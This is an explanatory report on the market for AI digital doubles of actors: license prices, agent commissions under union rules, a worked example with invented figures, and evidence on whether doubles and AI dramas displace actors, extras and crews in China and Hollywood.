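| A professional actor's face on a licensing platform | Up to 10,000 yuan | October 2026 | Sixth Tone |
| A lower-tier actor's or influencer's face for one project | 3,000–5,000 yuan | September 2026 | Tang |
| An unknown person's face for one project | 500–1,500 yuan | September 2026 | Tang |
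| A face on ActID for one episode | 99–500 yuan | July 2026 | PCWPlus |
| An ordinary person's face in one short video | About 100 yuan | October 2026 | Li |
| Fifty faces for one drama, in perpetuity | 10,000 yuan in total | September 2026 | Tang |
| An actor's avatar for corporate videos, after half a day's filming | Up to a few thousand euros | April 2025 | The Star |

These prices aren't directly comparable, because some cover an episode and others a whole project or a year. Some are also asking prices, which a performer may never receive. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* cites a range of $15 to $700 for a face license in China, which fits most of the figures above.

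Stars earn far more than everyone else. If Wang's fee was in yuan, which the report doesn't specify, she earned at least 333,000 yuan a year, more than 600 times what the director offered Dai. In the bulk deal, the producer pays 200 yuan for each person's face and never has to pay for it again.

The largest reported figure is $975 million for Khaby Lame's deal, according to Welborn's *Selling your AI digital twin*. This is a poor guide to what an actor could charge for a license, because the deal included many rights besides Lame's AI double.

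No reliable price for a Hollywood star's double is public, and there is too little information to estimate a market rate. ElevenLabs and FlareFlow aren't known to have disclosed what they paid Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey or Neymar. Prices on Chinese platforms are a poor guide to what a CAA client would accept.

### From the buyer to the performer

On a union job, the producer pays pension and health contributions on top of the performer's fee. The producer often pays through a payroll company. TV Tech's *XR Extreme Reach Expands Celebrity Payments To Support AI Performers In Advertising* reports that one such company has added digital replicas to its system for paying talent in commercials.

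The payment may then go to the performer's agency. SAG-AFTRA requires franchised agents, those the union has approved to represent its members, to forward film and television checks within three business days. The limit is five days for commercials and seven for checks from out-of-state institutions. A performer who receives a check directly has ten business days to pay the agent's commission. Many performers also pay a manager or lawyer a percentage of the same fee.

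Companies that provide the technology can also take a share. CAA scans its clients and stores the files without charge, so it presumably hopes to recover the cost through commissions. Sixth Tone reported that Chinese platforms take about 30%, which would leave a performer with 350 yuan from a 500-yuan license. If an outside company builds or runs the double, the buyer may pay its fee or it may come out of the performer's share, and the license should specify which.

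Health and pension contributions are harder to calculate when one deal covers several kinds of work. Under SAG-AFTRA Plans' guidelines for commercials, a company reports the whole payment to the benefit plans only if all of it is for services under the union contract. Otherwise, it reports only the covered share. If a star received $100,000 for a commercial and a chatbot, and the parties assigned half to each, only $50,000 would count. This matters most to performers with modest incomes, who need enough covered earnings each year to qualify for union health insurance. Income from a license to a technology firm with no union contract normally doesn't count toward that requirement.

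A licensed double can also earn residuals under the film contract, but an agent can take commission on only some of them. In Los Angeles, SAG-AFTRA's *16(g) Commission Chart* (2024) rules out commission on most residuals from foreign television and DVDs, unless the agent has negotiated better terms than the union's.

### Does the 10% limit cover a license?

American actors' agents usually charge 10%, the maximum that the union's rules for agents allow for most acting work. It is less clear whether that limit applies when an actor licenses a digital double.

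The older rules come from the Screen Actors Guild, which merged with the broadcast union AFTRA in 2012 to form SAG-AFTRA. The guild's *Codified Agency Regulations Rule 16(g)* (1991) limits an agent to 10% of what an actor receives for services in the motion picture industry, which includes television and commercials. An agent can't get around the limit by charging separately for photography, publicity or similar services. The rules also ban kickbacks from companies that provide these services. Charging a client to be scanned for a film role would closely resemble the extra fees these rules prohibit.

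But the rules define an actor's compensation in terms of employment contracts, and a performer who rents out a finished double may not be employed by anyone. An agency could argue that her license fee is exempt from the 10% limit. The union could reply that the 2026 film contract treats the double's work as a performance, with a daily minimum and residuals. The union's argument seems better for a part in a film, but it is much weaker for a chatbot, since the limit doesn't apply to fields of entertainment other than motion pictures.

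The largest agencies mostly follow a different set of rules. The guild's agreement with the Association of Talent Agents, the agencies' trade body, lapsed in 2002, and SAG-AFTRA directs members whose agents belong to the association to AFTRA's rules instead. Those rules (AFTRA, 2002) cover programs and advertising made or distributed by methods "which may be developed hereafter", which could easily include AI production. However, they apply only to performers' work in fields where AFTRA had a union agreement, so an agency and its client are probably free to set their own rate for a license to a technology firm.

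State law is similarly unclear. New York generally limits theatrical employment agencies to 10% of the pay for an engagement, and California requires talent agencies to file a schedule of fees with its labor commissioner. But both laws were written for agencies that find people work, and licensing a double may not count as finding work.

The union's guidance for agents doesn't yet cover digital replicas either. There is no entry for them in the 16(g) chart, in SAG-AFTRA's *12-C Commission Chart* (2024), which applies to agents under the AFTRA rules, or in the union's separate list of other payments. That list does allow commission on session fees, dubbing and the reuse of clips. Since SAG-AFTRA itself compares reusing a replica to reusing a film clip, an agent would have a good case for commission.

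An agent may still earn very little from a cheap license. For film, television and streaming work, the agent generally has to negotiate at least 10% above the union minimum before taking any commission on the session fee, and SAG-AFTRA calls that extra 10% the agent's "entire compensation". If this rule applies to a digital double rented at the daily minimum of about $1,283 plus 10%, the agent would get about $128. That wouldn't pay for much time negotiating approval rights or checking how the studio used the double.

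### An example with invented figures

Suppose an actor's day rate is $2,000 and a producer uses her double in place of four shooting days. At her day rate, she would be paid $8,000 per film. The producer instead offers a flat license fee of $25,000 for unlimited films, each with four days' worth of scenes. Her agent takes 10% in either case. The producer hasn't signed the union contract, so its rules on reuse don't apply.

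After commission, the actor keeps $22,500 if she takes the flat fee, or $7,200 per film if she is paid by the day. Daily pay would earn her $21,600 for three films, slightly less than the flat fee, and $28,800 for four. The flat fee therefore pays her less from the fourth film, which is the third time the producer reuses the double.

The result depends on the estimate of days but not on the 10% commission, which reduces both kinds of payment by the same percentage. If the producer decides that the scenes would have taken only three days, payment by the day falls to $6,000 per film before commission, and the flat fee pays less than payment by the day only from the fifth film onward.

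The actor could ask for the $25,000 as a non-refundable advance against $8,000 per film. She would get no further payment for the first three films, another $7,000 for the fourth and $8,000 for each one after that, all before commission. She would never earn less than under the flat fee.

If the agent charges 20% on licenses but still 10% on payment by the day, the actor keeps only $20,000 of the flat fee, and payment by the day would earn her more once the producer makes three films. The agent gets $5,000 from the flat fee but only $800 per film from payment by the day, which would earn the agent more only after seven films. If the producer makes between three and six films, the flat fee is worse for the actor and better for her agent.

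### What the agency gains

An actor can work on only one set at a time, which limits how much commission she can generate for her agent. Her double can appear in a game, a commercial and a film in the same week, while she acts in something else or takes a holiday. She and her agent both benefit from more licenses, as long as these don't reduce what she can earn elsewhere.

Agents and actors may disagree about how many licenses are too many. Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, said established actors should be careful during their prime because "the more you license, the fewer real roles you'll get". He advised little-known performers to sell early, saying prices will fall once the market has enough faces. Xing Tang, a newcomer who works as an extra in Hengdian, worried that she would have no leverage if producers had a cheap copy of her.

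A percentage commission gives the agent some reason to prevent overexposure. If a client loses a $1 million role because audiences are tired of her digital double, an agent who takes 10% loses $100,000. But the agent shares that loss only while representing her, and she may have moved to another agency by then. The agency can also put forward another client for the role, while she has only her own likeness to license and is the only one embarrassed by a bad commercial.

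An agent's and a client's interests can also differ over price. If an agent spends two weeks raising an offer from $100,000 to $110,000, the client gains $9,000 and the agent $1,000. The agent might earn more by closing the deal and starting on the next. This problem exists in ordinary acting work too, but a low-paying job takes up dates that a better-paying producer might want, so the agent has a reason to hold out. That reason disappears with a non-exclusive license, which doesn't take up any dates. A cheap license may still hurt the client later if other buyers hear what she accepted.

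An agency could also have a financial interest in the buyer or the company that makes the double. Under AFTRA's rules, an agent who produces a show can't take commission on a client's pay from it. The agent must disclose the interest in writing, and the client may choose someone else to represent her on that job. It is unclear whether these rules also cover a stake in a company that builds or stores doubles, so a client may want to ask whether her agency receives money from anyone else in the deal.

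### The agencies' case for owning the double

CAA argues that a client who owns a good double has more bargaining power. Alexandra Shannon's comparison with a bank, which Smith reported, is partly about legal claims against companies that bypass the client. There is also an economic argument. If a studio holds the only good scans of an actor, she can refuse to let it reuse them but can't easily offer them to anyone else. With her own copy, she can have a rival studio and a game publisher bid against each other for the double. The buyer also saves the time and cost of a new scan, and she can ask for part of that saving.

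This is a good argument for a star, because buyers want that particular person. CAA has an interest in making it, since the agency earns commission on the licenses. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but clients should judge the vault by the terms it helps them get, which CAA hasn't published.

Owning a digital double helps performers much less when few buyers want them. A production executive told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that companies mainly look for celebrities and microdrama influencers, Sixth Tone reported. Better image generation has also reduced the need for a real face as a reference, according to Li. Wang Jinlin has had no offers through ActID, but she expects the platform to flag unauthorized copies of her face and make producers apply before they use it.

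## Whether digital doubles take work from other performers

An actor who has never licensed her face can still lose a part to someone who has. She has no contract with the producer that would let her object, and she may never find out that the part existed.

A digital double takes work from a performer if the producer would otherwise have hired her. Counting the scenes in which doubles appear doesn't measure this, because some doubles do jobs that nobody would otherwise have had.

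### What the producer would have done instead

Two later *Star Wars* films used other actors to play Tarkin, the villain Peter Cushing had played in 1977. When a younger Tarkin appeared briefly in *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), the filmmakers put Wayne Pygram in heavy makeup. In *Rogue One* (2016), released 22 years after Cushing died, the filmmakers laid a digital copy of Cushing's face over a performance by Guy Henry.

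If the filmmakers would otherwise have used makeup again, the double didn't eliminate an acting job, although it hid Henry's face. If they would otherwise have cut Tarkin, Henry got the job because of the double. A producer today could also generate Tarkin without an actor performing the role, and then someone like Henry or Pygram would lose the part.

| What the producer would have done | The star | Other performers | Crew |
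|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed the star in person | Loses shooting days but collects a license fee | Her stand-in loses work | Loses those shooting days |
| Hired a different actor | Gains a fee | The different actor loses the part | Loses days only if the studio stops filming the scene |
| Dropped the project | Gains a fee | Anyone cast alongside the double gains work | Gains work, unless the studio generates everything |

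An older star who licenses a younger version of himself will often take a part from another actor. The Standard's *Action without actors* reports that Lawrence Ng, who is 62, was pleased with the AI production that used his younger face and said that AI performances and live acting can coexist. But Ng can't play a man of 20 in person, so without AI the producer would probably have hired a young actor. Joey Wang's deal with NetEase is harder to judge, since a game company could have designed a new character instead.

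Licensed voices take work from other performers in some uses but not in others. Most of the articles that a reading app reads aloud in Michael Caine's voice would never have had a paid narrator, but an advertiser who buys the same voice would probably have hired another voice actor otherwise. Dubbing is worse for other performers. If a star's double speaks Spanish in her own voice, the actor in Mexico who would have dubbed her loses the job, even if she consented to the double.

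Crews can lose work even when every actor is paid. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese microdrama production that cut some scenes and made others with AI. The core filming crew of about 30 stayed largely intact, but around 10 jobs in stunts and special effects disappeared. If the producer had generated whole episodes, most of the core crew would have had nothing to film.

Outsiders rarely know what a producer would have done without a digital double, and a producer who has used one has a reason to say that the project could not have been made otherwise. An early budget that set aside money for a supporting actor, or a casting notice that the producer later withdrew, would be better evidence than a statement the producer makes after the film comes out.

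Even a project that could only be made with a double can take work from other performers, because it competes for viewers. One extra film makes little difference, but thousands of extra series could make series that employ actors unprofitable.

### Ellison's argument for more work

David Ellison argues that high budgets keep original films from being made. On the November earnings call, Strange reported, he gave the example of *The Terminator*. He said James Cameron made it in 1983 for $4 million, with a lead who wasn't yet a major star, and that a shot-for-shot remake would now cost $60–70 million. Few studios would risk that much on a new filmmaker with an original idea. Ellison argued that AI could make budgets "more digestible" and let studios take such risks again.

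Ellison's figure for the original budget is too low. The film's backers first planned to spend $4 million but raised the budget before shooting began in 1984, and film references usually put the final figure at about $6.4 million, or roughly $20 million in today's money. His estimate therefore implies that making the same film now costs at least three times as much in real terms, though he didn't break down the increase into effects, wages and other costs. His argument still mostly holds, because a studio will take fewer chances at $60 million than at $20 million.

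The effect on actors depends more on where the savings come from. *The Terminator* needed puppets, miniatures and stop-motion animation for its metal skeleton. AI could make such effects much cheaper without replacing any actors, and Strange took this to be Ellison's plan. If that happens, and lower budgets get more films approved, actors gain. But a studio that can generate a convincing skeleton can also generate human characters, replacing the actors who would have played them.

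Ellison has already produced a *Terminator* film with a digital double. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) showed Arnold Schwarzenegger as he looked in 1984, using the body of the bodybuilder Brett Azar. Schwarzenegger also appeared at his real age. The double gave Azar work, though without showing his face, and meant the producers didn't have to cast a new actor as the young Terminator.

An invented example shows how many extra films a studio would have to make for Ellison's argument to hold. Suppose a studio makes 10 films a year, each with 1,000 days of acting work, and AI cuts the cost of each film by a third and the acting days by a fifth. If the studio spends the same total, it can make 15 films and will need 12,000 acting days instead of 10,000. If it makes 10 films and keeps the savings, it will need only 8,000. Actors as a group gain work only if the studio makes more than 12.5 films, which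 would mean spending more than half of the savings on new production.

Skydance may find that difficult because it is heavily in debt, and its lenders have a strong claim on whatever it saves. Ellison didn't promise a specific number of extra films or roles in the remarks that Strange quotes.

There is good evidence that cheap production can create acting jobs, but it comes from microdramas, which still film people. *Microdramas boom in a shrinking Hollywood as studios chase a TikTok audience* (Chmielewski, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the American platform CandyJar spends $100,000 to $300,000 on a microdrama of 50 to 75 episodes. One episode of an ordinary half-hour sitcom costs $2 million to $4 million. Robert Palmer Watkins, an actor who struggled to find work after the pandemic and the strikes, said microdramas had completely changed his finances. A Los Angeles warehouse owner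 who had planned to rent his space for occasional music videos now runs three microdrama studios.

In China, AI has made production cheaper still. *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series about monsters, received more than a million likes for each of its first three episodes on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The series has a team of three, according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026). One member, Hu Hai, said live-action production had been too expensive for small teams to attempt anything of this quality. Ellison's argument fits this case well, since the series probably wouldn't exist without AI. But its actors are AI-generated, so the series created work for its makers without employing a cast.

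Some American producers are also moving away from hiring actors. Bohan Zhang was filming a live-action microdrama in Queens, New York, in September 2025, but by June 2026 his company no longer hired actors, according to *No actors, no sets, all AI* (Liao, 2026).

### One star in many jobs

The economist Sherwin Rosen described in 1981 how technology can concentrate income among a few performers. A singer who could once fill only one hall a night can sell recordings to millions, and listeners who can all hear the best singer have less reason to pay the tenth best. Film gave actors the same reach. Before digital doubles, though, a film star had to turn up for each new part, which left many parts for other actors.

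A double relaxes that limit. If a star can do three films a year in person and license her double to six more, some of those six would otherwise have needed another lead. The actors most at risk of losing work are probably those just below the top, who get good parts because the first choice is busy. Actors who play small parts, such as a waiter for one day, are less at risk because a producer has no reason to pay for a famous face in those roles.

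Licensing may also discourage the kind of casting in Ellison's favorite example, *The Terminator*, which helped make Schwarzenegger a star because its makers took a chance on him. A producer who can license an established actor's likeness at a reasonable price has less need to take that chance, even on a film that AI has made cheap.

This has limits, because audiences may tire of seeing the same person, advertisers pay for exclusivity, and a star's fee can easily exceed an unknown actor's. No published data show how many parts licensed doubles have filled or who would otherwise have played them, so the concentration of income remains a prediction. Work and pay are already unequal among live performers in China. Wang Yuankai, a microdrama actor who had run out of work, told 澎湃新闻 that the 10 or 20 most popular actors on the platform Hongguo still had many dramas to film each month, at tens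 of thousands of yuan a day.

### What happened to China's microdrama actors

Wang entered the business in August 2025 and filmed 12 microdramas in about half a year. In the first half of 2026 he filmed two, both before the Lunar New Year. Zhang Xiaolei, who usually played cruel billionaires, had appeared in roughly 200 microdramas over about two years. The Ankler reported that he had received one booking in 2026 and was growing chilies to support himself.

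Both losses coincided with a huge increase in AI production. China's online video association counted about 128,000 new microdramas in the first quarter of 2026, about 122,000 (95%) of them AI productions. *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI microdramas a day in the first half of the year. There had been almost none a year earlier.

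Greg Wollner, an actor and producer in Beijing, linked his loss of work to ByteDance's release of Seedance 2.0. Before that, he had been working on three shoots a week; afterwards, "everything disappeared", according to Acento's *Actores chinos son eliminados de dramas mientras sus dobles de IA*. The timing makes AI a very likely cause, especially since several actors say directors who used to hire them now make AI dramas instead.

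But the 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of acting jobs have gone, because AI makes it cheap to release an enormous number of series, which would raise its share even if live-action production stayed the same. The remaining 6,000 or so dramas are a better guide to actors' work, but judging the loss requires comparing them with the number of live-action dramas a year earlier. Egypt Independent found sets falling quiet in the studio town of Hengdian, so live-action production has probably dropped a lot.

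Acento also cites a count by the analytics company DataEye, in which 89 of Douyin's 100 most popular animated dramas in May were AI productions. Animated dramas never showed actors' faces, so this count is more relevant to animators and voice actors than to on-screen actors.

Many people's work is at risk. PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* (2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that microdramas had created 700,000 jobs in China, and describes a studio owner whose business had fallen by 70%. The estimate covers crew as well as cast, and it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Reporters also tend to look for people with a striking story, so a handful of interviews can't show how many actors have lost work or how much they have lost.

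### Replacement by one's own copy

Most of this displacement doesn't seem to involve licensed doubles. AI microdramas usually have invented faces, and ActID, the licensing platform that Wang Jinlin joined, had placed only about ten people by July. Even if other platforms had placed a hundred times as many, they would account for very few of the 122,000 AI dramas released in three months. Performers lost most of the work to generated video before a market in real faces developed.

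Some actors say that copies of themselves took their jobs. gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, describes performers who had to supply voice recordings and detailed likeness data to keep working, and whose employers then let them go. Labor disputes over AI displacement were also rising. It is unclear how many actors this happened to, or how often employers then used the copies of the people they had dismissed.

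The double directly replaced the actor only if the employer used it in the next series. If the employer used an invented face instead, she lost the job to AI, and would have lost it even if she had refused to hand over her data.

The practice may nevertheless be spreading. Wu Weibin, a microdrama actor, told The Standard that some crews now won't cast actors who refuse to sign over their likeness. An actor who agrees gets one job but gives the producer the means to make later shows without her. The American microdrama actors who have seen AI versions of themselves in unfamiliar shows are in a similar position, but they never agreed to it. They lost control of their faces, and any actors the shows would otherwise have hired, whether them or others, lost work.

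### Extras

Extras are easier to replace than leads because viewers pay them little attention, and filmmakers were replacing them long before generative AI. *The Lord of the Rings* and *Game of Thrones* used software to create whole armies (Michigan Public, 2023). Hardly any producer would have hired that many extras, so the digital soldiers displaced far fewer performers than the number shown on screen.

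The scans that extras worried about in 2023 were different because they copied people a producer had already hired. Rebecca Safier, a background actor in Los Angeles, had her body scanned on set without knowing what the studio would use the scan for. She also worried that extras who objected would get a reputation for being difficult and lose future bookings. If a producer hires 50 extras for one day of a three-day crowd scene and uses their doubles for the other two, the extras lose 100 days of work between them, assuming the producer would otherwise have brought them all back.

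Since 2023, SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract has barred producers from using digital replicas of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number of union extras it requires. Once a producer has met that minimum, a large crowd can still be mostly digital.

Producers have a financial reason to go further. According to Duke University's overview of AI in film production, the investor Kevin O'Leary, who acted in *Marty Supreme*, argued that AI figures could have replaced the film's many extras. He thought the director could have made two films with the money. Ellison makes the same argument about effects. A second film would create parts for leads, but if it also used AI figures in the background, extras would lose work on both films.

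No one knows how many days of work American extras have lost to doubles. In Hengdian, China, Li Jiao'e had worked his way up to small speaking roles before his bookings vanished in early 2026, according to Resonate's *Are China’s Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?* (2026). Many extras become actors through small parts like his, so losing those parts could leave fewer experienced performers later.

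### Los Angeles was losing jobs before doubles were good enough

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University. Production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. These figures cover the whole industry, including camera operators and set builders, so they don't measure actors' employment.

Doubles are unlikely to explain most of the decline, because generating a complete photorealistic scene became practical only around the start of 2026, when most of the jobs had already gone. Streaming companies ordered an unusually large number of shows in 2022, then cut back. The number of scripted series for American adults fell from about 600 that year to 516 in 2023, partly because strikes by writers and actors stopped production for months. Producers also took work to states and countries with better tax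 incentives.

Mergers also reduce production. Paramount and Warner Bros. used to be separate buyers, so a project that one rejected could go to the other. Skydance now owns both, and if the combined company approved fewer films, actors could lose work even if Ellison never licensed a double. If it also used doubles, no one could tell from job figures alone how much of the lost work was due to them.

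Chmielewski and colleagues reported that American traditional television, a business of about $125 billion, could shrink by as much as $15 billion a year as viewers cancel cable. Microdramas were expected to bring in $1.5 billion in the United States in 2026, far too little to offset that decline. In better news for actors, spending on US film production rose 4% in the latest quarter, helped by tax incentives.

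Comparing different kinds of workers could help isolate the effect of doubles. If a production moves from Los Angeles to London, actors, drivers and makeup artists in Los Angeles all lose work, but if a studio films in Los Angeles and uses doubles in the background, extras should lose many more days of work than drivers. Public data don't compare workers in this way. Studios' job advertisements only hint at where they are investing. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026) reports a *Los Angeles Times* count in which nearly 30 of 250 vacancies at the major studios in late June 2026 were related to AI. The count doesn't show whether those studios hired fewer actors.

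Performers' earnings are also hard to interpret. *A un bolo de quedarse sin médico* (Cubillo, 2026) reports that many Hollywood actors were close to losing their health insurance in November 2026. But their position was already weak before AI. During the 2023 strike, the union said that about 86% of its members earned less than the $26,470 a year needed to qualify for its health plan. With so many performers near or below that threshold, losing a few days' work could matter a lot, whether the cause is a double or a canceled series.

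### Tilly Norwood

People also disagree about whether Tilly Norwood, Particle6's synthetic performer, takes work from actors. Eline Van der Velden, the former actor who created Norwood, says the character creates work. Her team has grown sixfold since the company turned to AI, and the new employees include actors, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*.

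That may well be true of Particle6, but counting the jobs at one company leaves out any lost elsewhere. The team was also small to begin with, so a sixfold increase may amount to few jobs.

In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA objected that the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood used "stolen performances to put actors out of work", according to Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025). Norwood's creator, Eline Van der Velden, replied that the character was "experimentation, not substitution". But according to Michigan Public (2025), she had earlier called Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman and said she was talking to talent agencies about representation. Actors understandably took this as a plan to compete with them.

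Whether an AI actor takes work from people depends on what the studio would have done without it. Particle6 announced in July 2026 that it was developing *Misaligned* with Tilly Norwood in the lead, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. The company would probably not be making it without the character, so anyone it hires for the film gains work. If another studio gave Norwood a part written for a human, an actress would lose a role.

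None of this is direct evidence about licensed doubles. A double is valuable because audiences already know the person, and Norwood had no existing audience. A producer could use her instead of an unknown actress, but a producer who wants to sell a film on a star's name would need the star's agreement.

### Whether audiences accept doubles

Audiences could limit displacement by refusing to watch. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, argues that unions have great leverage because people still prefer human performances, according to *Support Artists Not Algorithms*. Evidence from China weakens this argument. *Master of Feng Shui*, a fully AI-made series, reportedly reached 100 million views on Douyin within 12 hours, and VML, a marketing agency, says the AI share of top charts rose from 7% to nearly 40% in a year. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress in China who has lost most of her work to AI dramas,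 says she is "obsessed" with them and falls asleep listening to them.

A director quoted by PetaPixel thinks most viewers don't mind whether a drama uses AI. But the dramas in question are cheap series made for phones, and viewers may expect more from an actor's performance in a two-hour film. High viewing figures also can't show whether the same people would have preferred a human cast at the same price.

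Productions that actually used digital doubles have had mixed results. New Lines Magazine describes a 2020 Chinese series, reputed to be a flop, whose makers swapped in a new face instead of hiring another actor. *Rogue One* earned more than $1 billion, although some viewers found the digital Cushing unsettling. *The Flash* (2023) briefly showed digital versions of dead Superman actors and lost a great deal of money. In each case, the story, the marketing and the rest of the cast could easily have mattered more than the double. A fair test would show similar groups of viewers the same scene with the actor, her double and an invented face, first without identifying them and then with labels.

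Chinese viewers have complained that AI characters look alike, describing men and women, young and old, all with the same face. *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem* (Lu, 2026) reported that Hongguo told creators to stop using nearly identical faces and planned a campaign against the most overused ones.

This dislike of generic faces helps people who license their own, and 澎湃新闻 links it to the growing demand for real faces. But this demand doesn't bring back the acting work, because the producer needs only the face. Wang Yuankai received offers of 400 yuan to use his face in an ordinary AI drama and 1,500 yuan for an expensive one. He turned them down, partly because the price was low and partly because he feared that licensed faces would leave actors like him with even fewer parts.
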